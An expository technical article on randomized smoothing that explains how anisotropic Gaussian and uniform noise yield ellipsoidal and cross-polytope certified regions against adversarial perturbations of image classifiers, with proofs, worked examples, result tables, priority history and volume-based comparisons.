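# Anisotropic noise and ellipsoidal certified regions in randomized smoothing

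## What does randomized smoothing certify, and why is the usual region a ball?

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose prediction provably stays the same when the input changes by a limited amount. It runs an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, on many copies of the input with different random noise in each, and returns the class that comes up most often. A theorem then uses the frequency of that class to define a region around the input where the prediction cannot change. In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every pixel (isotropic noise), and the region is a ball. Anisotropic noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others, gives an ellipsoid, which can have a far larger volume than the ball.

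Randomized smoothing addresses a weakness described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image, and called the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. An image is a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ for which the classifier puts x + δ in a different class from x. Its size is usually measured by the L2 norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

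Researchers have proposed many heuristic defences, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate only proves that it is stable. Most practical methods are also conservative, so a prediction may be safe against a perturbation that they fail to certify.

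### The guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary network, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where the noise ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I), a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions. The guarantee applies to g, and smoothing does not make f itself more robust.

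Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most likely class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A at x + δ whenever

‖δ‖ < σ·r, with r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. The quantity r is the margin. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or architecture. Earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave similar guarantees with smaller radii.

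### Why a half-space is the worst case

Noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and for a fixed perturbation δ, noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The two clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of copies that f labels A can fall from the first cloud to the second.

Suppose an opponent can choose any f that gives A a share p_A of the original cloud, and wants A's share of the moved cloud to be as small as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on how best to tell two distributions apart, the opponent should give A the points with the lowest ratio of moved density to original density until the share p_A is used up. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio at a point z is exp(a·δᵀz + b), where a and b are constants and a is positive, so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Points with equal ratios therefore form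 hyperplanes perpendicular to δ, and the opponent's best region for A is the half-space on the near side of one of them.

Along δ, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the worst-case classifier's flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. If the centre moves a distance ‖δ‖ towards that boundary, A's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A therefore stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·r.

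Notice that the direction of δ has dropped out and only its length is left. An isotropic cloud looks the same from every side, so the opponent can set up an equally damaging sheet in any direction, always at the same distance. That is why the region is a ball. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the ball is no artefact of a loose proof: for any perturbation longer than σ·r there is some base classifier with exactly these values of p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer. (The result needs p_A + p_B to be at most 1 for the values in use, which is a mild condition.)

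*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains a second proof, which bounds how fast a class's score can change as the input moves. The score is Φ⁻¹ of the class's probability under noise, and it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A's score falls at most that fast and the runner-up's rises at most that fast, so closing a gap of 2r between them takes a distance of at least σ·r.

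The half-space bound is exact for a two-class linear classifier. Smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same geometry to infer the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. A linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must have an error at a distance of about 0.23, and most of the test points in that study lay close to the linear prediction. For other classifiers, the bound can be very pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier that gives one class in a band around the input and the other class everywhere else, with just under half of the noise falling in the band. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere,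 so no perturbation can change it, yet p_A is barely above one half and the certified radius is close to zero.

### Computing a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' version, with their usual settings, works as follows.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies, count how often the candidate appears, and compute a lower confidence bound on its probability (the Clopper–Pearson bound for a proportion) that holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
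3. If the lower bound exceeds ½, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The procedure estimates the candidate class's probability from fresh samples because reusing the first draw would overestimate the probability of a class that won partly by luck. If the candidate is wrong, the procedure usually abstains. A class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most ½, so its lower bound can exceed ½ only if the bound fails, which happens with probability at most α.

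The procedure uses 1 − p_A, the largest possible value of p_B, for the runner-up, so the margin simplifies to r = Φ⁻¹(p_A). This shrinks the margin only slightly when one rival class has most of the remaining probability, as Cohen and colleagues usually observed. But it rules out any certificate when p_A is ½ or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that separate estimates of the two probabilities can still certify a positive radius in that case, and that they help most when the noise is strong and the votes are spread over many classes.

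Suppose σ = 0.5 and the lower bound on p_A is 0.99, which requires roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to agree. With p_B set to 0.01, the margin is ½(2.33 + 2.33) = 2.33 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1.0 could at worst lower A's probability from 0.99 to about 0.63. At length 1.16, the worst case reaches one half and the guarantee stops. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change a single pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels each.

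The confidence level refers to the random draws of noise. For each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, this allows up to ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where n is the number of samples, and the margin cannot exceed about 3.8. This limit rises very slowly with n, and sampling takes time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting the class without a radius is much faster because 100 samples are usually enough.

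### How much noise?

The radius is σ times the margin, so raising σ increases the radius if the margin stays the same. But more noise also obscures the image, so f makes more mistakes and p_A falls. In the example above, doubling σ to 1.0 would keep the radius at least 1.16 as long as p_A stayed above about 0.88. Whether p_A stays that high depends on the network and the image.

The standard measure is certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least that value. At radius 0, it is plain accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured these percentages on CIFAR-10.

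| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The abrupt zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which at σ = 0.25 is 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95, so no certificate at that noise level can reach radius 1.0. Going from the weakest noise to the strongest lowers plain accuracy by 36 points but allows certificates at radii that the weaker noise cannot reach. The same tradeoff appears on ImageNet, where σ = 0.25 gave 67% plain accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while σ = 1.0 gave 44% plain accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0.

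Beyond some point, adding more noise no longer increases the certified radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analysed inputs whose class occupies a bounded or narrow region of space and found that the certified radius first grows with σ and then shrinks to zero, because the noise moves most noisy copies of the input outside the region. In its experiments, the average certified radius peaked between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

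Training affects how far σ can be raised before the classifier loses too much accuracy. A network trained only on clean images tends to fail on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with noise of the same σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this dependence on noisy training as one of the method's two main limitations. Resolution also matters, because an image that carries its information more redundantly can tolerate more noise. If a classifier averages every two-by-two block of pixels, the averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the radius.

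Many papers summarize the certified accuracy curve by the area under it. This equals the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should drop this metric. Because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input increases its margin from 2.3 to 3.0, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.45 on a hard input adds nothing. In their example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 samples per input, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average certified radius of 0.913, higher than the 0.909 of a classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9. They also found that training methods with a high average certified radius had lower p_A on hard inputs than plain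 noisy training. These are good reasons to read the average only alongside the certified accuracies.

### What the ball leaves out

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the certified radius from the robust radius, which is the true distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The certified radius can never exceed the robust radius. So even a perfect ball-shaped certificate must stop at the nearest point on the smoothed classifier's decision boundary, however far away the boundary is in other directions.

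In other directions, the decision boundary can be very far away. For linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, showed that the random noise needed to change the prediction grows as √d times the distance to the boundary. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so √d is about 55. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a similar pattern in deep networks, where the boundary appears relatively far from an input in most random cross-sections through it. These results concern ordinary classifiers, and the smoothed version of a deep network may have a different boundary. Smoothing doesn't change the boundary of a linear classifier, though, so the safe region is still an entire half-space. The certified ball covers only part of that region and touches its edge at a single point.

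*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) calls the ball a sufficient but not a necessary condition for robustness. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy dataset. At one input, the boundary curves around so closely that the best ellipse is nearly a circle. At another, the boundary lies mostly to one side, and the best ellipse is considerably larger than the best circle. How much of the robust region a ball leaves out therefore varies from input to input. A long average distance to the boundary does not guarantee a large ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid has to avoid the boundary in all directions at once.

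If the noise is isotropic and we know only p_A and p_B about f, the ball is the largest region anyone can certify, so a better proof cannot enlarge it. To certify points outside the ball, we have to learn more about f or change the noise. The simplest change is to give the dimensions unequal variances, which stretches the ball into an ellipsoid.

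## Why does noise of unequal variance certify an ellipsoid?

If the noise ε comes from N(0, Σ) instead of N(0, σ²I), the smoothed classifier g and the margin r keep their definitions, except that p_A and p_B are now the class probabilities under the new noise. What changes is the way the theorem measures a perturbation. It guarantees that g returns A at x + δ whenever

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < r.

We call the left side the scaled length of δ. When Σ is diagonal, it is the square root of the sum of (δ_i/σ_i)², which measures each entry of δ in standard deviations of the noise in that dimension. The perturbations that satisfy the condition fill an ellipsoid with semi-axes r·σ_i. If every σ_i equals σ, the scaled length is ‖δ‖/σ and the ellipsoid is the usual ball of radius σ·r.

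The guarantee depends on how much the noise cloud around x overlaps the same cloud around x + δ. Moving the cloud by 0.5 in a dimension where σ_i = 0.25 shifts it by two standard deviations, so the two clouds overlap little. Where σ_i = 1.0, the same move is only half a standard deviation, and the clouds still mostly overlap. The guarantee therefore allows larger perturbations in dimensions with stronger noise.

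### Rescaling the input

The shortest proof changes the units of the input so that the noise becomes isotropic. Let Σ^(1/2) be the square root of Σ, which has the σ_i on its diagonal when Σ is diagonal. If s is standard noise from N(0, I), then Σ^(1/2)s has the distribution N(0, Σ).

1. Write the input in the new units as z = Σ^(−1/2)x, and define a new classifier f′(z) = f(Σ^(1/2)z), which converts its input back to the old units and hands it to f.
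2. Add standard noise to z. Since f′(z + s) = f(x + Σ^(1/2)s), the new classifier gives each class the same probability under isotropic noise as f gives it under anisotropic noise. The values of p_A, p_B and r are therefore the same.
3. Apply the isotropic theorem to f′ with σ = 1. The theorem holds for any base classifier, and f′ is one, so its smoothed version returns A at z + δ′ whenever ‖δ′‖ < r.
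4. Convert back. A step δ′ in the new units is the step δ = Σ^(1/2)δ′ in the old ones, so ‖δ′‖ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and the ball of radius r turns into the ellipsoid.

This proof also shows that, for a fixed Σ, the ellipsoid is the largest region that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation outside the isotropic ball, there is a base classifier with the given p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. Rescaling is reversible, so a corresponding counterexample exists for any perturbation outside the ellipsoid.

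Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove the theorem without rescaling, by repeating the Neyman–Pearson argument for a general Σ. At a noise value v, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is exp(vᵀΣ⁻¹δ − ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Points with equal ratios again form parallel hyperplanes, but these are perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ instead of δ. After a shift by δ, A's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)). The two bounds are equal when √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = r.

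The sampling procedure is the same, except that the noise is now drawn from N(0, Σ). It still estimates only a lower bound on p_A. If that bound is correct, the certificate holds for the entire ellipsoid, so the confidence level does not have to be divided among the directions. The proof requires g to use the same Σ at x and at x + δ. Hong and colleagues' claim that noise computed separately for each input is also sound depends on this condition.

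### A two-dimensional example

For an input with two entries, noise with σ = (0.25, 1.0), and p_A = 0.99 with p_B = 0.01, the margin is 2.33. The certified ellipse has semi-axes 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 and 1.0 × 2.33 = 2.33, and the largest disc inside it has radius 0.58.

| Perturbation δ | L2 length | Scaled length | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 2.40 | No |
| (0, 2.0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | Yes |
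| (0.3, 1.5) | 1.53 | 1.92 | Yes |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | 2.50 | No |

The longest perturbation in the table is certified even though the shortest is not. In the worst case, the perturbation (0.3, 1.5) lowers A's probability from 0.99 to Φ(2.33 − 1.92), or about 0.66.

The worst-case boundary for that perturbation is perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ = (4.8, 1.5), so its normal points mostly along the first axis, even though δ points mostly along the second. The noise along the first axis is so weak that moving 0.3 there shifts the cloud by 1.2 standard deviations, nearly as much as the 1.5 standard deviations from moving five times as far along the second axis.

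With σ = 0.5 in both dimensions and the same p_A, the certified region would be a disc of radius 1.16, with the same area as the ellipse. Stretching the noise increases the certified area only if p_A is higher under the stretched noise than under round noise with the same product of standard deviations.

### Bounding how fast the score changes

Eiras and colleagues derive the same ellipsoid by bounding how quickly each class's score can change as the input moves, without comparing two clouds. Their argument extends the second proof of the isotropic theorem and has three parts.

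The first part (their Proposition 1) turns a bound on a function's gradient into a bound on its total change. If the gradient at a point is v, a small step δ changes the function by about vᵀδ. The largest value of vᵀδ over all steps of scaled length 1 is √(vᵀΣv), called the dual norm of the gradient. If this norm is at most L everywhere, adding up the small changes along the straight line from x to x + δ shows that the function changes by at most L times the scaled length of δ. Such a function is called L-Lipschitz.

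The second part (Theorem 1) repeats the last step of the isotropic proof, with scaled length in place of distance. If every class's score is L-Lipschitz, class A keeps the highest score as long as the perturbation's scaled length is less than 1/(2L) times the initial gap between the top two scores.

Proposition 2 shows that L = 1 for the smoothed classifier when the score is Φ⁻¹ of the class probability.

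1. Let p be the probability of a class, let s be standard noise, and let u be a direction of length 1 in the rescaled units. The rate at which p changes in that direction equals the expected value of f(x + Σ^(1/2)s)·uᵀs, where f now stands for the base classifier's output for that class, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Consider every possible f whose average output is p. The expected value is largest if f spends all of its output where uᵀs is largest, so the extreme f is 1 where uᵀs ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere.
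3. For this f, the expected value is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of the standard normal. No class probability can change faster.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two rates gives exactly 1.

The gap between the two scores is 2r, so with L = 1 the second part certifies every perturbation of scaled length up to r (Corollary 1). The transformation by Φ⁻¹ is essential because the probability can change by 0.40 per unit of scaled length at p = 0.5, but by only 0.027 at p = 0.99. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 1 by just enough to make the maximum rate of change the same everywhere.

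The extreme f in step 2 is a half-space, the same worst case as in the Neyman–Pearson proof. Its score changes at the maximum rate everywhere along u, including at x, so the bound is exact. A Lipschitz proof with a looser L certifies a smaller region. For noise from a mixture of Gaussians, Eiras and colleagues bound the slope of the probability itself, without Φ⁻¹, and certify a scaled length of (p_A − p_B)/√(2π). The covariance in this scaled length comes from averaging the components' inverse covariances. With one component and p_A = 0.99, this formula gives 0.39, while Corollary 1 gives 2.33 for the same noise. The smaller figure is still a valid certificate, but most of the loss comes from the proof, not the classifier.

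The Lipschitz argument also works whether the base classifier outputs probabilities or a single class, and it extends to other norms whenever someone can calculate L.

### Where the ellipsoid touches a linear boundary

For a two-class linear classifier, the ellipsoid reaches the decision boundary exactly for any noise covariance Σ. Suppose the classifier returns A when wᵀx + b is positive, and let m be its value at the input. Adding noise ε changes m by wᵀε, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Therefore p_A = Φ(m/√(wᵀΣw)), p_B = 1 − p_A, and the margin is r = m/√(wᵀΣw).

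In rescaled units, a perturbation in the ellipsoid is a vector of length at most r, and it lowers wᵀx + b the most when it has length r and points opposite to Σ^(1/2)w. The decrease is then r·√(wᵀΣw), which equals m. The ellipsoid therefore touches the boundary at one point, δ = −mΣw/(wᵀΣw), and every other point in it is on A's side. Zero-mean noise still does not move a linear boundary, so this is the boundary of both f and g.

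Here are three linear classifiers under the noise from the earlier example, each with p_A = 0.99. All three have the same certified ellipse, with semi-axes 0.58 and 2.33.

| Weights w | Distance from x to the boundary | Point where the ellipse touches it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.58 | (−0.58, 0) |
| (4, 1) | 0.80 | (−0.41, −1.64) |
| (1, 1) | 1.70 | (−0.14, −2.26) |

The distance in the middle column is the radius that isotropic noise would certify. For w = (1, 0), the unequal noise loses nothing, because the classifier ignores the second entry. Raising σ₂ to 1000 would lengthen the ellipse and leave p_A at 0.99. For w = (1, 1), the unequal noise is a bad choice. The largest disc inside the ellipse has radius 0.58, about a third of the 1.70 that isotropic noise would certify, and the ellipse has less than half the area of the isotropic disc. The ellipsoid touches the boundary whatever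 the variances are, so touching it doesn't show that the shape suits the classifier.

### Why the L2 guarantee depends on the smallest σ_i

The largest L2 ball inside the ellipsoid has radius r·min σ_i. An attacker limited only by the L2 length of the perturbation δ can put all of it into the least noisy dimension, where the ellipsoid extends only this far, so no larger ball fits. A ball of this radius does fit, because dividing each entry of δ by its own σ_i gives a vector no longer than dividing every entry by the smallest σ_i.

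A single dimension with little noise can greatly shrink the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. Suppose 3,071 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image have σ_i = 0.5, the last has σ_i = 0.05, and p_A is 0.99. The ball has radius 0.12, compared with 1.16 if the last value had the same noise as the others. If a dimension has no noise, Σ has no inverse and the ellipsoid is flat. Hong and colleagues suggest then adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which gives a valid certificate with a thin ellipsoid.

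If the noise is correlated between dimensions, the per-dimension standard deviations no longer determine the enclosed ball. The axes of the ellipsoid then point along the eigenvectors of Σ (the directions in which the noise is uncorrelated), and the semi-axes are r times the square roots of the eigenvalues. Rotating the noise in the two-dimensional example by 45 degrees gives each entry a standard deviation of 0.73. The enclosed disc still has radius 0.58, not the 1.70 that r times 0.73 would give, because the noise is as small as before in the direction that raises one entry and lowers the other. Storing correlations also takes a lot of memory. An ImageNet input in Hong and colleagues' setting has 150,528 entries, so its full covariance matrix has about 22.7 billion. In practice, Hong and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues all use diagonal matrices.

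Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, state their theorem entirely in terms of the enclosed ball and observe that larger variances in the other dimensions do not affect its radius. This holds when p_A is fixed, but extra noise can change p_A. For a linear classifier, extra noise can never increase the radius. The enclosed ball has radius m·min σ_i/√(wᵀΣw), which is at most the true distance to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖, and equals it only if w lies entirely in the least noisy dimensions. A nonlinear network could behave differently, particularly if it was trained on the unequal noise, but the formula itself gives no gain in the L2 radius, so any gain has to be shown by measurement.

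### Shifting the mean

The noise can also have a nonzero mean μ. Adding noise from N(μ, Σ) to x and classifying the result with f is the same as adding noise from N(0, Σ) to x and classifying the result with f(· + μ). Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, the ellipsoid's formula does not contain μ. The shift moves the original and perturbed clouds together, so they stay δ apart.

The probabilities change because the images passed to f are now centred on x + μ. Consider a one-dimensional classifier with a single boundary, σ = 0.5, and an input on A's side with p_A = 0.60. The margin is 0.25 and the certified radius is 0.13. Shifting the noise mean by 0.5 away from the boundary raises p_A to 0.895 and the radius to 0.63.

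If every input gets the same μ, this gain brings new errors. The shift has moved the boundary of g by 0.5 into B's region, so inputs of class B near the old boundary are now classified and certified as A. A fixed shift has the same effect as relabelling part of the input space, and training could have moved the boundary anyway. Hong and Hong instead train a second network to choose μ for each image, so that the noise moves an input near the boundary towards the centre of its class. This could help inputs on both sides of the boundary at once, but μ then varies with the input, so moving x to x + δ may also move the mean, which the argument about the two clouds assumed was fixed.

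### Other noise, other shapes

Gaussian noise gives ellipsoids because the L2 norm suits it. Uniform noise suits the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Eiras and colleagues draw each entry of the noise uniformly from −λ_i to λ_i, so the cloud is a box, and certify every δ with

|δ_1|/λ_1 + … + |δ_d|/λ_d ≤ p_A − p_B.

In two dimensions the region is a diamond whose corners lie at distances λ_i(p_A − p_B) along the axes. In more dimensions it is a generalised cross-polytope, an L1 ball stretched by a different factor along each axis.

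The proof considers what happens when the box shifts a short distance h along axis i. The box loses a slab at the back containing a fraction h/(2λ_i) of the noise and gains an equal slab at the front. In the worst case, f assigns class A to every point in the lost slab and to none in the gained slab, so any class's probability changes by at most h/(2λ_i). A's probability falls and the runner-up's rises, each by at most this amount, so the gap p_A − p_B closes no sooner than the formula allows.

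Half-widths of 0.43 and 1.73 give standard deviations of 0.25 and 1.0, matching the Gaussian example. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the corners are at 0.42 and 1.70, closer to the center than the ellipse's 0.58 and 2.33. The corners can never lie beyond the half-widths of the box, because p_A − p_B is at most 1, whereas the Gaussian margin grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, except that sampling limits how large it can be.

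For uniform noise, the Lipschitz proof certifies a smaller region than it could. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) analysed uniform noise of equal width in every dimension by directly comparing the boxes of noise around the original and perturbed inputs. If the half-width is λ, the fraction of the noise that the two boxes share is the product of the terms 1 − |δ_i|/(2λ), and the certificate holds as long as this product exceeds 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2. The product is never less than 1 minus the sum of the |δ_i|/(2λ), so the region contains the whole cross-polytope from the Lipschitz proof, and their boundaries meet only at the corners. With p_A − p_B = 0.98, a two-dimensional perturbation with equal entries can have entries of up to 0.57λ under the product formula and 0.49λ under the L1 formula. At the same margin, the entries allowed by the product formula approach 37% larger when the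 perturbation spreads evenly over many dimensions. The Lipschitz bound is exact for each small step, but the classifier that is worst at the start of the path is not the worst later on, whereas with Gaussian noise the same half-space is the worst throughout.

Hong and colleagues made the rescaling argument fully general in the theory behind their method, UCAN. Suppose that some isotropic noise ε certifies every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, where R depends on p_A and p_B and ‖·‖ is whichever norm the original theorem uses. Replace the noise by Sε + μ, where S is any invertible matrix. Then the certificate covers every δ with ‖S⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R, where R now uses the probabilities under the new noise. The proof is the change of units again, and it needs no knowledge of the distribution beyond what the original theorem supplies. (They write Σ for S and call it a covariance matrix, but it multiplies the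 noise directly, so the covariance of standard Gaussian noise becomes SSᵀ.)

Their table applies the theorem to a range of existing certificates. Three of its entries, for two classes and a diagonal S, appear below. Here λ_i is the scale of the Laplace distribution in dimension i.

| Noise | Norm | Certified perturbations | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | L2 | √(Σ_i (δ_i/σ_i)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Ellipsoid |
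| Laplace | L1 | Σ_i \|δ_i\|/λ_i ≤ −ln(2(1 − p_A)) | Cross-polytope |
| Gaussian | L∞ (the largest absolute entry) | max_i \|δ_i\|/σ_i ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d | Box |

In the table, Σ_i means a sum over the dimensions. The box in the third row lies inside the ellipsoid in the first, so it adds no protection. At a corner of the box, every |δ_i|/σ_i equals Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, so the scaled length is exactly Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the corner lies on the ellipsoid's surface. For CIFAR-10, with p_A = 0.99, the box allows each colour value to move by only 0.042 of its σ_i. The theorem has the same strengths and weaknesses as the isotropic result it starts from, including this √d.

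### Who proved it first

The ellipsoid first appeared in the appendices of two papers from February 2020, one by Fischer and colleagues and the other by Li and colleagues. Both groups wanted to certify classifiers against changes such as rotation, translation and brightness, so they added noise to the parameters of the transformation, such as the angle, instead of to the pixels. Adding a vector to the image is a special case of such a transformation. Fischer and colleagues proved the theorem for any covariance matrix but used only the case Σ = σ²I. Li and colleagues proved it for a diagonal matrix. They had a practical use for unequal variances, because contrast and brightness have different units and their noise need not have the same strength.

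Eiras and colleagues credit both papers in a footnote and describe the earlier proofs as more involved than their own. In 2021 they made the ellipsoid a certificate for pixel perturbations in its own right, and contributed the Lipschitz proof, the cross-polytope and a method for enlarging the region.

Hong and Hong present their 2022 theory as the first for anisotropic noise, but they also acknowledge Eiras and colleagues' work and say the theoretical results are the same. The theorems as stated differ slightly, because Hong and Hong's covers only the ball inside the ellipsoid that Eiras and colleagues' covers.

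Hanbin Hong and Yuan Hong also wrote the 2025 UCAN paper, with three co-authors, and it looks like a development of their 2022 paper. Both papers generate means and variances with small convolutional networks of similar design and illustrate the idea with nearly the same figure. The later paper adds the general transformation theorem, certifies the full region, and reports its volume alongside the radius of the enclosed ball. It does not cite the 2022 paper, so the connection is an inference from the shared authors and methods.

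## How can certified regions of different shapes be compared, and what does volume reward?

Two balls around the same input are easy to compare, because the larger one contains the smaller one. Ellipsoids are often harder to compare. The disc and the ellipse in the two-dimensional example have the same area, but only the disc contains the perturbation (1.0, 0), and only the ellipse contains (0, 2.0). Eiras and colleagues propose two criteria. One certificate is superior to another if its region contains the other's, and regions can also be compared by volume, even when neither contains the other.

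### Containment

The first criterion applies to one input at a time, and only if both smoothed classifiers predict the same class there. If region 1 contains region 2, the first certificate rules out every attack that the second does. This is true whatever perturbations the attacker can make, so the comparison doesn't require deciding which perturbations matter. However, it leaves many pairs of regions unranked, such as the disc and the ellipse.

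Checking whether an ellipsoid contains an isotropic ball takes a single comparison. Suppose isotropic noise with standard deviation σ gives a margin r₁, so the ball has radius σ·r₁, and anisotropic noise with a diagonal Σ gives a margin r₂. The ellipsoid contains the ball if

r₂·min σ_i ≥ σ·r₁.

The left side is the radius of the enclosed ball, so the condition requires this ball to be at least as large as the isotropic one. Eiras and colleagues use it only as a sufficient condition for containment, but it is also necessary, because no larger ball fits inside the ellipsoid. An ellipsoid therefore contains the isotropic ball only if its L2 radius is at least as large, regardless of the lengths of its other 3,071 semi-axes. For cross-polytopes the test is the same, with the smallest λ_i in place of the smallest σ_i.

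An ellipsoid whose smallest σ_i is half of σ passes this test only if the margin at least doubles, for example from 1.16 to 2.33, which means raising p_A from 0.88 to 0.99. Sampling caps the margin at about 3.8, so such an ellipsoid can't pass if the margin under isotropic noise is already above 1.9, which corresponds to a p_A above 0.97.

ANCER, the method that Eiras and colleagues built on these criteria, chooses a separate set of σ_i for every input. They counted how often its L2 radius was at least as large as the radii from two isotropic methods, one with a fixed σ and one with a σ chosen for each input. This was true for 94% and 90% of test inputs on ImageNet, depending on how the network was trained, and for 83%, 73% and 50% on CIFAR-10. The paper also calls ANCER's certificate superior on more than 90% of inputs for all but one network, but that figure comes from comparing volumes.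 By the paper's own definition of superior, the radius percentages are the relevant ones.

The radius of the enclosed ball depends on two factors, the smallest σ_i and the margin. At a fixed margin, larger variances in other directions do not enlarge the ball. Eiras and colleagues compared the two factors for one CIFAR-10 network, and gave the isotropic method 100 extra optimization steps to rule out that it had stopped too early. ANCER's smallest σ_i had much the same distribution as the isotropic σ, but its margins were considerably larger, so the ball grew mainly because of the margins. They think the margins grew because the unequal noise is better aligned with the decision boundary, so the network classifies more of the noisy copies consistently.

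### From volume to the proxy radius

The volume of the certified ellipsoid in d dimensions is

V = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · r^d · σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first factor is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the rest is the product of the semi-axes r·σ_i. A ball of radius R̃ has the same first factor multiplied by R̃^d. Setting the two volumes equal and taking the d-th root gives

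R̃ = r·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d).

The proxy radius is the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, and it equals the ordinary certified radius when the noise is isotropic.

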